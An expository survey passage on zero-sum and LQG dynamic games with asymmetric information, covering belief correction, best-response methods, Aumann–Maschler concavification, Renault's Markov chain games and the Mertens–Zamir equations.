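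In *Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2023), Ben Hambly, Renyuan Xu and Huining Yang study games in which both players observe a shared state with private noise. Each player uses the opponent's actions to correct their own belief about the state.

A one-step example shows the size of such a correction. Let the state and each player's noise have variance 1. Player 1 estimates the state as y₁/2 from y₁ alone, with error variance 1/2. Suppose player 2 is expected to choose u₂ = k·y₂/2, where k is not zero. Player 1 sees this action, works out that y₂ = 2u₂/k, and corrects the estimate to (y₁ + y₂)/3, which reduces the error variance to 1/3. The action also reveals player 2's estimate to player 1.

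Player 2 can exploit this inference. Secretly adding d to the action shifts player 1's estimate by 2d/(3k), and an equilibrium strategy must make such distortions unprofitable. An action reveals the whole estimate only if it has enough components, so a single-number action cannot reveal separate estimates of position and velocity.

### Best replies that add layers

When the players share no observations and cannot see each other's actions, neither approach is available. Guan, Shames and Summers (2025), in *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games*, let the players take turns replying to each other's strategies. Player 1 minimises the long-run average of

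XᵀQX + U₁ᵀR₁U₁ + U₂ᵀR₂U₂,

and player 2 maximises it. R₂ is negative, so player 2 also pays for effort.

The calculation starts with player 2 doing nothing, so player 1 faces an ordinary one-player problem and needs a filter with n variables. Player 2 then replies to that fixed strategy and must track both the state and player 1's estimate, which takes 2n variables. For the next reply, player 1 must track the state and all 2n of player 2's variables, or 3n in total. In round k, player 1's strategy has (2k − 1)n variables and player 2's has 2kn.

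The method considers only linear strategies of this form, without randomisation. An equilibrium among these strategies remains an equilibrium when players may use any strategy, because the best reply to a fixed linear strategy is an optimal one-player LQG controller, which is linear. The method may miss other equilibria, though. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that two team members who both use nonlinear strategies can sometimes do better than any linear pair.

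The 2026 version by Guan and colleagues also allows jamming, in which a player's action can distort the opponent's measurement. The opponent doesn't see the action, so the filter has to estimate its effect rather than subtract it.

If the replies converge, they give an equilibrium within this class, but Guan and colleagues leave a general proof of convergence open. They say that player 1's optimal cost can never fall from one round to the next and player 2's can never rise, because each reply is exactly optimal, but optimality alone does not guarantee this. For example, suppose player 1 chooses u to minimise u² − v² + 4uv and player 2 chooses v to maximise it. The equilibrium is u = v = 0. Starting from v = 1, player 1 replies with u = −2, player 2 with v = −4, and player 1 with u = 8. Player 1's optimal cost drops from −5 to −80, and the replies move further and further from the equilibrium.

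In the experiments, however, the replies converged. In one game, a spacecraft chases another, starting 100 metres behind it. The state is their relative position and velocity in a plane, and each craft has a noisy sensor for position only. The pursuer's average cost is 97.40 if the evader does nothing. With both sides active, it converged to 104.52 after 11 rounds. If both had perfect information, it would be 38.47, so poor information raises the pursuer's cost much more than the evader's manoeuvres do.

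Convergence slowed when Guan and colleagues lowered the penalty on the evader's effort from 10 to 9.2, close to the level below which the evader could make the cost unbounded. The method then needed 40 rounds, but the value rose only to 105.24. The deeper layers of estimates also made little difference. Strategies from the first round gave a cost of 107.54, about 3 percent above the value after eight rounds, by which time the evader's strategy tracked 64 variables.

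Jamming had a small effect in these tests. With equally capable craft, it raised the pursuer's cost from 98.03 to 98.52. When the pursuer had half the manoeuvrability in one direction and a much noisier sensor, the cost rose from 253.37 to 256.65.

Guan and colleagues explain the fast convergence by measuring how strongly a player's actions can move the extra variables and how clearly those variables show up in the player's observations. In 1,000 random stable systems with four state variables, on average more than 80 percent of these measures were below 0.0001. A theorem from the 2025 paper bounds the error from replacing the matrices used to compute such measures with simpler ones. The theorem supports the explanation but does not bound how much a player loses by ignoring the deeper layers.

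### One estimate per player

The regress can also be cut off at the start. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, let each player keep only one estimate zᵢ, with as many components as the state, and use a linear strategy Uᵢ = Kᵢzᵢ. They also assume that each player expects the other's estimate to equal their own:

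E[zⱼ | zᵢ] = zᵢ.

This is an approximation. In the two-period example above, player 1 would guess player 2's estimate by weighting the observations by 0.20 and 0.60, when the correct weights are 0.20 and 0.40.

The assumption gives a filter of fixed size. Player 1 replaces the unknown action K₂z₂ with K₂z₁ and predicts the next state as (A + B₂K₂)z₁ + B₁U₁. If eᵢ = X − zᵢ is player i's error, player 1's error before the next observation is

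(A + B₂K₂)e₁ − B₂K₂e₂ + W.

This formula contains both players' errors and player 2's strategy K₂, so the filters depend on the strategies, which in turn depend on the filters.

The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Fix K₁ and K₂. Work forward in time to find the joint covariance of the errors and how much weight each filter should give to new observations.
2. Fix the filters. Work backward in time to find the expected remaining cost, which is quadratic in X, e₁ and e₂, and new values of K₁ and K₂.
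3. Repeat until the strategies and filters stop changing.

In the backward step, let Q₁₁, Q₁₂ and Q₂₂ be the coefficients on the players' actions in the expected remaining cost, and Q₁₀ and Q₂₀ those that link the actions to the state. The new strategies solve

Q₁₁K₁ + Q₁₂K₂ + Q₁₀ = 0 and Q₂₁K₁ + Q₂₂K₂ + Q₂₀ = 0,

where Q₂₁ is the transpose of Q₁₂. Q₁₁ has to be positive definite and Q₂₂ negative definite, so that each player's choice is a genuine optimum.

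Guan and colleagues call the result an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It satisfies both sets of equations if the steps converge, but the paper does not prove that they do. A player who formed a better estimate of the opponent's estimate might also gain by deviating.

The method is tested on another pursuit game and compared with the best-response method. A version for infinite horizons repeats single forward and backward steps until the covariance and cost matrices converge. The table gives the pursuer's average cost. The penalty on the evader's effort also differs between the cases.

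| Sensors | Evader does nothing | Best-response method | One estimate per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally noisy | 0.002625 | 0.002895 | 0.002872 |
| Pursuer's nearly exact, evader's nearly useless | 0.001092 | 0.001092 | 0.001193 |
| Pursuer's nearly useless, evader's nearly exact | 3.8583 | 4.0241 | 3.8623 |

Guan and colleagues report gaps of 1, 8 and 4 percent between the two methods, although the printed costs give about 9 percent for the second case. They conclude that the method works best when the sensors are similar.

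The gaps look different when compared with what the evader adds to the pursuer's cost. With equal sensors, the evader adds 0.000247 under the simpler method and 0.000270 under the best-response method, so the simpler method captures about nine-tenths of the effect. When only the evader sees well, it adds 0.004 under the simpler method and 0.166 under the best-response method, so the simpler method misses nearly all of the evader's advantage. When only the pursuer sees well, the evader has no measurable effect under the best-response method, but the simpler method raises the pursuer's cost by 9 percent. The assumption that both players have the same estimate is least accurate in the two cases where only one player sees well.

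## Zero-sum games with one informed player

Suppose one player sees the state, the other sees only the actions, and each player's gain is the other's loss. The informed player can use the information to get a higher payoff now, but doing so reveals it to the other player, which lowers later payoffs. Laraki and Sorin, in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*, treat this trade-off as the central issue in such games.

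A guessing game makes the trade-off easy to calculate. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. In each period, both players name 0 or 1 at the same time. Player 2 owes player 1 one unit if both numbers equal the state, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 pays after the last period, so the payments reveal nothing about the state during play. If there is only one period, player 1 names the true state and earns 1/2 on average, whereas naming a number at random would earn 1/4.

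Now suppose the game lasts two periods, and the state stays the same between them with probability p, where p is at least 1/2. If player 1 names the true state with probability x in period 1, the expected payment in that period is x/2. Player 2 then assigns probability 1 − p + (2p − 1)x to the new state being the number player 1 named. In period 2, player 2 names the other number, so player 1 earns p − (2p − 1)x on average. Raising x from 1/2 to 1 raises the expected payment in period 1 by 1/4 and lowers the expected payment in period 2 by p − 1/2. In period 1, player 1 should therefore name the true state if p is below 3/4 and choose at random if p is above 3/4.

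### When the state never changes

Aumann and Maschler's theorem applies when nature draws the state once and the players then repeat the game many times. Payoffs are averages per period. A number v is the long-run value if, for every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy that earns at least v − ε in every sufficiently long game, and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most v + ε. Because the same strategy must work in all sufficiently long games, the players need not know exactly when play will end.

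Let q be player 2's initial belief about the state. If player 1 ignored the state, the players would in effect repeat a game whose payoffs are averages over the states, weighted by q. Let u(q) be the value of this average game, in which nobody uses any information. The theorem is that the long-run value equals

cav u(q),

where cav u, the concave hull of u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of u.

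In the guessing game, let q be the probability of state 1. In the average game, player 1 receives q if both players name 1 and 1 − q if both name 0, so the value is u(q) = q(1 − q). This function is concave, so player 1 can do no better in the long run than by ignoring the state. At even odds, player 1 earns 1/4 per period, half as much as in a single period. If player 1 instead had to pay when both numbers matched the state, u(q) would be −q(1 − q) and its concave hull would be zero. Player 1 should then always name the number that is not the state, which reveals the state at once.

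Sometimes the best strategy reveals only part of the information. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, take the following payoffs to player 1 from Aumann and Maschler. Player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 chooses L or R:

| State | T and L | B and R | Any other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bad | −2 | −1 | 0 |

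If q is the probability of the good state, the average game pays 3q − 2 when the players choose T and L, and 3q − 1 when they choose B and R. Its value u(q) rises from −2/3 at q = 0 to zero at q = 1/3, stays at zero until q = 2/3, and then rises to 2/3 at q = 1. At q = 1/2, the informed player earns zero by ignoring the state. Revealing it also earns zero on average, because the two states are then worth 2/3 and −2/3.

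The hull at q = 1/2 is 1/6, which player 1 can earn as follows. In the first period, player 1 plays B if the state is bad, and plays T or B with equal probability if it is good. After T, player 2 knows that the state is good. After B, the probability that it is good is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. From then on, player 1 ignores the state. If the first move was T, player 1 plays T with probability 2/3 in every later period and earns 2/3. If it was B, player 1 always plays B and earns at least zero on average. The first period's payoff does not matter in a long game, and player 1 starts with T a quarter of the time, so the overall payoff is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6.

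Through a technique called splitting, player 1 can replace the belief q with any beliefs q₁, …, q_S whose average, using weights λ₁, …, λ_S, equals q. On seeing state k, player 1 chooses s with probability λ_s q_s(k)/q(k), and then plays the strategy suited to the belief q_s. Player 1 can thereby earn Σ λ_s u(q_s), and the highest such average over all splittings of q is cav u(q).

Player 1 cannot earn more than cav u(q) in the long run, because player 2's belief can change only slightly in most periods. Given player 1's strategy, Bayes' rule implies that the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs equals today's belief. With two states, the expected squared changes over N periods therefore add up to at most q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. The average size of a change is then at most 1/(2√N), or 0.005 for 10,000 periods. When the belief hardly changes, player 1 must be acting almost identically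 in both states, and so earns hardly more than u at the current belief. These beliefs average to q, so the average of u over them is at most cav u(q). *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) uses the same link between steady beliefs and unused information for payoffs that do not depend on any finite number of periods.

Player 2 can enforce this limit without knowing player 1's strategy by repeatedly playing an optimal strategy for an N-period game, ignoring the history from earlier repetitions. This holds player 1 to the N-period value, which approaches cav u(q) at a rate of 1/√N.

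### When the state moves

Renault's *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* studies games in which the state follows a Markov chain that neither player influences. Player 1 sees each new state before acting, and both players see all actions.

Let W_N(q) be the value of the total payoff over N periods, when player 2's belief about the current state is q. Then W₀ is zero, and

W_N(q) = max over γ, min over y of { r(q, γ, y) + Σₐ P(a | q, γ) W_{N−1}(qₐM) }.

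Here γ is player 1's prescription, y is player 2's mixed action, and r is the expected payoff in the current period. After player 1 takes action a, Bayes' rule updates the belief q to qₐ. Multiplying qₐ by the transition matrix M then gives the belief about the next state. The two-period calculation for the guessing game is an example.

W_N is concave in q because player 1 can split the belief. The recursion uses only player 1's average payoff over the states, so it avoids the jumps that arose in Alice and Bob's game. It also gives player 1 an optimal strategy that depends only on the common belief and the current state. Player 2 may need to use more than the belief, as Bob did. Laraki and Sorin analyze the uninformed player's strategies using a separate "dual game".

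The value of a long game depends largely on how much of what player 2 learns remains useful. If nature draws a new state independently every period, learning today's state does not help player 2 predict tomorrow's. Player 1 can therefore use the information fully every time, and each period has the same value as a one-period game. If two states alternate with certainty, the players can treat each pair of periods as a single period, which reduces the problem to one with a fixed state.

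Many chains lie between these extremes. In the guessing game with p below 1, player 2's knowledge gradually goes out of date. If player 1 stops using information, the distance between player 2's belief and 1/2 is multiplied by 2p − 1 each period. With p = 2/3, a belief of 1 falls to 2/3, then to 5/9. With a fixed state, a single release of information at the start can keep the belief where player 1 wants it, but here player 1 has to release information repeatedly. Player 1 can also play optimally for N periods, ignore the state until the belief is close to 1/2 again, and repeat. Renault uses this argument to show that the long-run value is the same for every initial belief, provided the chain can reach every state from every other and does not cycle.

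A harder case combines temporary and permanent information. Suppose the state either moves between a and b or stays at c forever. Player 2 benefits only briefly from learning whether the state is a or b, but permanently from learning whether it is c. If a and b are equally likely, player 1 can always play T in a and B in b, and toss a fair coin to choose between them in c. Player 1's action then depends on the state but gives no information about whether the state is c.

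Renault calls a strategy non-revealing if it leaves unchanged what player 2 knows about the long-run behaviour of the state. Such a strategy must ignore a fixed state but can still use one that moves. Renault proves that every such game has a long-run value. To find it, one lets the initial belief settle into its long-run pattern and then takes the concave hull of the value of a restricted game, in which player 1 must use a non-revealing strategy. This value is hard to calculate because the restricted game no longer repeats a single average game.

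Renault showed that player 2 has an optimal strategy in the long game, and Abraham Neyman later proved that both players do. It makes no difference whether player 1 sees player 2's actions. The existence result does not extend to all games in which the players' actions influence the state. A long-run value may also fail to exist when both players have private information.

### Renault's example

The guessing game with persistence p is Renault's own example of a game whose value is hard to compute. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, found an optimal strategy for player 1 when p is between 1/2 and 2/3. Suppose player 2 believes that the state is 1 with probability q, where q is at least 1/2. Player 1 then does the following:

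- In state 0, name 0.
- In state 1, name 1 with probability (1 − q)/q, and otherwise name 0.

When q is at least 1/2, the events "the state is 1 and player 1 names 1" and "the state is 0 and player 1 names 0" each have probability 1 − q under this strategy, so player 1 earns 1 − q whatever player 2 does. Player 1 cannot guarantee more in that period, because player 2 could name the less likely state. When q is below 1/2, the two states swap roles. The strategy is greedy in the sense that it takes the largest current payoff, but it reveals less than always naming the true state would.

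With p = 2/3 and even odds at the start, only three beliefs ever occur:

| Belief in state 1 | Player 1 tells the truth in state 1 | Player 1 tells the truth in state 0 | Payoff | Next belief after 1 | Next belief after 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Always | Half the time | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | Always | Always | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | Half the time | Always | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the long run, the belief is 1/2 in two-fifths of the periods, so player 1 earns 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.4 per period. Player 1 would earn 1/3 by always telling the truth and 1/4 by ignoring the state.

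Player 2 has a simple optimal strategy for p between 1/2 and 2/3. In each period, with probability 2p/(4p − 1), player 2 names the number that player 1 did not name last time. This probability is 4/5 when p = 2/3. Player 1 is then more likely to receive a payoff after the state has changed than after it has stayed the same. Hörner and colleagues show that player 1 can earn at most p/(4p − 1) against this strategy, and earns exactly that amount by playing the greedy strategy. The value is therefore p/(4p − 1), a result that Alexandre Marino obtained independently.

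The example also contradicts a remark by Renault that the value would be the same if player 1 knew all future states from the start. Let p = 2/3 and suppose player 1 knows one state ahead. If the state is about to change, player 1 names the current state. If it is about to stay the same, player 1 names it with probability 3/4. Player 2 then learns nothing about the next state, so player 2's belief remains at 1/2. Player 1 names the current state with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6 and earns 5/12 ≈ 0.417 per period, which is more than 0.4.

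### When the state persists for longer

Above p = 2/3, player 2 can no longer infer from player 1's last action which state is more likely. For example, suppose p = 0.7 and player 1 has just revealed that the state was 1, so player 2 believes the new state is 1 with probability 0.7. If player 1 now names 0, that belief falls only to about 0.53. Player 2's simple strategy still guarantees that player 1 earns at most p/(4p − 1), but player 2 may be able to do better by remembering more.

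The greedy strategy's own payoff is easy to calculate for any p. Call it a reset when player 1 names the likelier state, because this proves that player 1 told the truth. The probability of a reset equals player 1's expected payoff in that period, so the long-run payoff is the fraction of periods with a reset. If mₙ is the probability of the likelier state n periods after the new belief takes effect, with no further reset, the payoff is

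1 ÷ (1 + m₀ + m₀m₁ + m₀m₁m₂ + …).

(If the belief is exactly 1/2, both actions reveal the state, but only one counts as a reset.)

Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, prove that the greedy strategy is optimal for p up to about 0.719. They construct a strategy for player 2 that depends on everything player 1 has done since the last reset, and show that the greedy strategy is a best reply to it. The time since a reset has no upper limit, so player 2's strategy may have to distinguish infinitely many situations, but their proof reduces the problem to a finite set of inequalities. They also tested 10,000 random values of p between 0.719 and 0.732, and for each found conditions that guarantee optimality.

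The greedy strategy is not optimal at p ≈ 0.7328 or at p = 3/4. Bressaud and Quas show this by changing it slightly, only at one belief q just above 1/2 and at its mirror image, 1 − q. At q, player 1 now names 1 with a small probability ε in state 0, instead of never, and names 1 slightly less often in state 1, which keeps player 2 indifferent. The current payoff falls from 1 − q to (1 − ε)(1 − q), but naming 1 no longer proves that the state was 1, and the resulting beliefs are worth more to player 1 later.

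| Persistence p | Greedy strategy's payoff | Upper bound p/(4p − 1) | Is the greedy strategy optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Yes |
| 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.380 | 0.389 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.353 | 0.375 | No |
| 0.7589 | 0.348 | 0.373 | Yes |
| 0.9073 | 0.246 | 0.345 | No |

The greedy strategy is optimal again at p ≈ 0.7589, a special case that Hörner and colleagues solved. Only four beliefs recur in this case, so player 2's strategy has to cover only four situations. Bressaud and Quas conjecture that the greedy strategy is suboptimal for almost every p above a threshold near 0.732. At p ≈ 0.9073, player 1 earns less with it than the 0.25 available from ignoring the state.

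### Very frequent moves

When p is close to 1, many periods usually pass before the state changes. One can study this case by letting the players move more and more often while the state changes at a fixed rate per unit of time. Let λ₁ be the rate at which the good state turns bad, λ₂ the rate at which the bad state turns good, and r the rate at which players discount future payoffs.

Pierre Cardaliaguet, Catherine Rainer, Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille proved that the value converges as the time between moves shrinks to zero. Let q(t) be player 2's belief in the good state at time t. The limit value v(q) is the largest possible value of

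E[ ∫₀^∞ r e^{−rt} u(q(t)) dt ],

when player 1 controls how the belief jumps, subject to two constraints. The belief must start at q on average, and its average movement must follow the chain's drift toward the long-run probability of the good state, q* = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). Player 1 now earns only u(q(t)) at each moment, because the state rarely changes between two moves and any useful information is quickly revealed.

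In the guessing game, u is concave, so randomness in the belief can only lower player 1's payoff. Player 1 should therefore ignore the state. At even odds, the limit value is 1/4 if both states change at the same rate.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show how to calculate the limit value for any game with two states. It is the only continuous concave function v that is differentiable except perhaps at q* and meets the following conditions. For every belief q other than q*,

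(q − q*) v′(q) + μ(v(q) − u(q)) ≥ 0, where μ = r/(λ₁ + λ₂).

The left side must equal zero wherever (q, v(q)) is an extreme point of the region below the graph, meaning a point that is not inside a straight segment of the graph. At q*, v must be at least u, and must equal u if (q*, v(q*)) is extreme. Player 1 reveals information where the graph is straight and hides it where the graph is curved. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the boundaries between the straight and curved intervals in finitely many steps, and a strategy for player 1 that is nearly optimal when periods are short.

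The game with good and bad states gives a more interesting solution. Suppose the bad state is permanent and the good state turns bad at a rate equal to the discount rate, so q* = 0 and μ = 1. The conditions then give:

| Player 2's belief q in the good state | What player 1 does | Limit value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the belief at 1 until it jumps to 0.434 | 0.077 |
| Between 0.434 and 1 | Splits it at once between 0.434 and 1 | On the line joining the values at the ends |
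| From 0.434 down to 1/3 | Reveals nothing while the belief drifts down | −1/(9q) |
| 1/3 | Keeps the belief at 1/3 until it jumps to 0 | −1/3 |
| Between 0 and 1/3 | Splits it at once between 0 and 1/3 | q − 2/3 |
| 0 | Has nothing left to reveal | −2/3 |

The boundary at 0.434 is the positive solution of 3q² + q − 1 = 0. If both players initially know that the state is good, player 1 keeps proving that it still is. Player 1 stops when the state turns bad, and sometimes stops while it is still good, at a rate of 0.77λ₁. When player 1 stops, the probability that the state is good is therefore 0.77 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 0.434.

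While the belief is 1, player 1 earns at a rate of 2/3. If player 1 revealed every change honestly, the value at that belief would be zero, because the expected discounted gains at rate 2/3 would cancel the expected discounted losses at rate −2/3. Stopping early at random raises the value to 0.077.

### More patience and lower value

The limit theorems don't show how the value approaches its limit as players become more patient. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) proves that the value never rises with the discount factor δ if the chain starts from a stationary distribution. In the guessing game, even odds are such a distribution. With p = 2/3, the value falls from 0.5 at δ = 0, when only the first period counts, to 0.4 as δ approaches 1.

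The value depends on the starting distribution. If both players know the first state, player 2 names the other number and player 1 earns nothing in the first period. The value is then zero at δ = 0 and approaches 0.4 as δ approaches 1, so player 1 benefits from patience.

Shaiderman first proves the result for persuasion games, in which an informed sender commits to a policy for sending messages to a receiver, and then extends it to Renault's games. The proof uses a game in which the receiver's memory is erased with a fixed probability in each period. If the game starts from an unchanging distribution, every erasure restarts it. The random time between erasures acts like discounting, since more frequent erasures make long-term plans less important. Shaiderman then adds an opponent of the sender who can cause further erasures, and uses this new game to compare different discount factors.

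For chains that reach every state and do not cycle, the gap between the discounted value and its limit shrinks faster than (1 − δ)^α for every α below 1. The known bound for a fixed state shrinks more slowly, at order √(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999, √(1 − δ) is 0.01 and (1 − δ)^0.9 is about 0.00025, although the actual bounds also involve constants.

### Choosing when to stop

In a stopping game, a player's only decision is when to end play, so an informed player can reveal information by waiting. De Angelis, Palczewski and Smith (2025), in *Martingale Theory for Dynkin Games with Asymmetric Information*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in zero-sum stopping games with almost any division of information. They track each player's expected payoff separately over time, because players who know different things value the same situation differently. The two payoffs agree only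 on average, before the players receive their private information.

Their framework covers two ways for an uninformed player to learn. If the hidden variable affects only the payoffs, the player can learn only from the fact that the opponent has not stopped. If it also affects how a visible process moves, the player can learn from that process too.

The earlier stopping game, in which only the paying player knows whether X will end at 0 or 1, has an explicit solution. In the equilibrium De Angelis and colleagues construct, a paying player who knows that X will end at 1 may stop at the start if the receiving player's belief in that outcome is too high. After that, this player randomises between stopping and continuing only when X equals its highest level so far, M.

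The common belief is therefore a function of X and M, so the receiving player needs to remember only the path's highest level. The receiving player stops when X falls below a boundary that depends on M. In an example with linear payoffs, the expected payment is strictly lower when the paying player knows the end than when neither player does.

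## Zero-sum games with private information on both sides

When only one player has private information, that player decides how much to reveal and when, but when both players have some, it also matters who reveals first.

### One payoff for every equilibrium

Let J(g₁, g₂) be player 1's expected payoff, which player 2 pays. If (g₁, g₂) and (h₁, h₂) are both equilibria, neither player gains by deviating from either one, so

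J(h₁, g₂) ≤ J(g₁, g₂) ≤ J(g₁, h₂) ≤ J(h₁, h₂) ≤ J(h₁, g₂).

The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoff, and any equilibrium strategy for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for player 2. But in the broadcast-channel game, different equilibria had different payoffs, and the users had to agree on which one to play.

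The goal is therefore to find a single number, the value of the game. The lower value is the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee, and the upper value is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, and if the two are equal, that number is the value of the game. Every finite zero-sum game with perfect recall has an equilibrium and therefore a value.

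### Two private states that never change

*The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with lack of information* (Mertens and Zamir, 1971) solved the two-sided version of Aumann and Maschler's model. Nature draws k and l once, independently. Player 1 sees k, player 2 sees l, and both see all actions. Payoffs are per-period averages.

For example, let k and l each be 0 or 1. In every period, player 1 picks one of the two numbers k − l and k + l − 1. At the same time, player 2 picks a plus or minus sign for each number. Player 1 earns the chosen number with its sign, and the players settle up after the last period. Let p be player 2's belief that k = 1, and q player 1's belief that l = 1. If neither player used any private information, the two numbers would be worth p − q and p + q − 1 on average. Player 2 would choose signs that make both negative, and player 1 would pick the one closer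 to zero. The average game therefore has the value

u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |p + q − 1|).

Let v_T(p, q) be the value of the game with T periods. Mertens and Zamir proved that v_T converges as T grows, and that its limit is the only continuous function w that satisfies

w = vex max(w, u) and w = cav min(w, u).

Here cav is the concave hull in p with q fixed, and vex is the convex hull in q with p fixed, which is the largest function that is convex in q and nowhere above the given one.

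The second equation describes how player 1 can secure w. If u is at least w at the current beliefs, player 1 ignores k and earns at least w from the average game. If u is below w, player 1 can reveal enough about k to split p into beliefs at which u is at least w, without lowering the average of w. The first equation describes the corresponding strategy for player 2.

In the example, write x for the distance of p from 1/2 and y for the distance of q from 1/2. The equations then have this solution:

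| Beliefs | Limit value w |
|---|---|
| x at most 1/8, y at most 1/4 | −1/8 |
| y at least 1/4, x at most 2y² | 2y² − y |
| x at least 1/8 and at least 2y² | −x − y + 2y√(2x) |

At even odds, u is 0, which is above −1/8, so player 2 has to reveal something. Player 2 moves q to 1/4 or 3/4. Now u is −1/4, which is too low for player 1, who moves p to 3/8 or 5/8. With p = 5/8 and q = 3/4, the two numbers average −1/8 and 3/8, so u = w = −1/8 and neither player needs to reveal any more.

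### Why the infinite game may have no value

The limit value does not have to be a long-run value in the sense of the previous section, where one strategy must work in every sufficiently long game. Suppose player 1 needs such a strategy. Player 2 can wait until player 1 has revealed almost everything that the strategy will ever reveal, and then choose what to reveal about l. In the example, at even odds, player 1 has these options among others:

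| Player 1 moves p to | Player 2's best response | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (reveals nothing) | Reveal l | −1/2 |
| 1/4 or 3/4 | Reveal nothing | −1/4 |
| 0 or 1 (reveals k) | Reveal nothing | −1/2 |

The middle option is the best, so player 1 can guarantee only −1/4. If player 2 must commit first, player 1 can always make one of the two numbers worth zero on average. For example, if player 2 moves q to 3/4, player 1 moves p to 1/4 or 3/4. So player 2 can hold player 1 only to 0. In general, player 1 can guarantee cav vex u, and player 2 can hold player 1 to vex cav u. When these bounds differ, as they do here, the game has no long-run value.

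A known final period resolves the standoff because each period of delay then hurts the player who waits. Player 1 earns 0 per period instead of −1/8 until player 2 reveals something, and then earns −1/4 per period until player 1 responds. In an infinite game, a finite delay does not affect the long-run average payoff.

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found the condition under which the infinite game has a value. Mertens and Zamir extended their results to a larger class of games in *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information*. The value can also depend on what the players know about the length of the game. According to *The Value Of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, any number between the two bounds is the value of some long finite game in which the players have different information about the number of periods.

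### Private states that move

In *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (Gensbittel and Renault, 2018), k and l follow independent Markov chains that neither player influences. Each player sees their own current state before acting, and both see all actions but not the payoffs. Gensbittel and Renault prove that v_T still converges.

Renault's idea of non-revealing play extends to both players. A recurrence class is a set of states that the chain never leaves after entering and in which it keeps returning to every state. Play is non-revealing if it does not change the opponent's belief about the class. Let v̂ be the limit value of the game in which both players must use non-revealing strategies. If every state belongs to a recurrence class and the chains do not cycle, the limit of v_T solves the equations of Mertens and Zamir with v̂ in place of u. Other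 chains reduce to this case because the players can wait until the chain has almost certainly entered a class and treat each full cycle as one period.

If each chain has only one class, the players have no permanent information. The limit value is then the same for all initial beliefs, and it is also a long-run value, because either player can occasionally ignore their own state until the opponent's belief settles, a technique from Renault. If only player 1's chain has several classes, v̂ does not depend on q and the equations reduce to a concave hull in p.

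The general proof divides the game into blocks of many periods. At the start of each block, player 1 compares v̂ with w at the current beliefs, splits p if v̂ is too low, and then plays optimally in the non-revealing game. This would secure w if player 2 revealed nothing about the class of l during the block. Any information player 2 does reveal can cause an error, but player 1's belief about the class can move only a limited amount in total, so the average error vanishes as the number of blocks grows.

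One block length has to work for all beliefs, so the values of the non-revealing games must converge uniformly. Proving this is the hardest step, because the set of non-revealing strategies changes with the beliefs. For payoffs between −1 and 1, Gensbittel and Renault show that these values change by at most three times the change in beliefs, however long the game.

Player 1 must know player 2's strategy to calculate the belief about l. A belief calculated this way is enough to find the value of a finite game, but it does not give player 1 a single strategy that works against every opponent. The proof also requires the chains to be independent. If they were correlated, a player's own state would be evidence about the opponent's class, so beliefs could change even when the opponent revealed nothing.

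The limit value is hard to calculate. Even with fixed states, it may be a function that no finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, which never happens when both players see the state.

### The shape of the value

The functions v_T are concave in p and convex in q. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, extend this property to finite zero-sum games in which both players influence the state and receive private, possibly correlated observations.

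Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the players' histories, each consisting of one player's own observations and actions so far. The past strategies determine a joint distribution σ(θ₁, θ₂), and the value V_t(σ) of the rest of the game depends on those strategies only through σ. One can write

σ(θ₁, θ₂) = m₁(θ₁) · c₁(θ₂ | θ₁),

where m₁ is the marginal distribution of player 1's history and c₁ is the conditional distribution of player 2's history given player 1's. The theorem is that V_t is concave in m₁ as long as c₁ stays fixed. If one instead factors σ into m₂(θ₂) and c₂(θ₁ | θ₂), V_t is convex in m₂ as long as c₂ stays fixed.

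We prove the first half by fixing player 2's strategy for the rest of the game. Player 1 knows θ₁, so the best payoff player 1 can expect from then on, ν(θ₁), depends on c₁ but not on m₁. The average Σ m₁(θ₁)ν(θ₁) is therefore linear in m₁. Player 2 chooses the strategy that minimizes this average, and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

Concavity can fail if the conditional distribution changes. Suppose each player privately sees a fair coin, and player 1 earns 1 for naming the side that player 2's coin shows. The value is 1 whether the coins always match or always differ. An equal mixture of these two distributions makes the coins independent, so the value falls to 1/2. The marginal distributions are the same in all three cases.

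If the players' types are independent, c₁ is the distribution of player 2's type, so the earlier property of v_T follows. In general, a value calculated at one distribution gives information only about distributions with the same conditional. Some solvers use this information to avoid calculating every value separately.

### Programs for the upper and lower values

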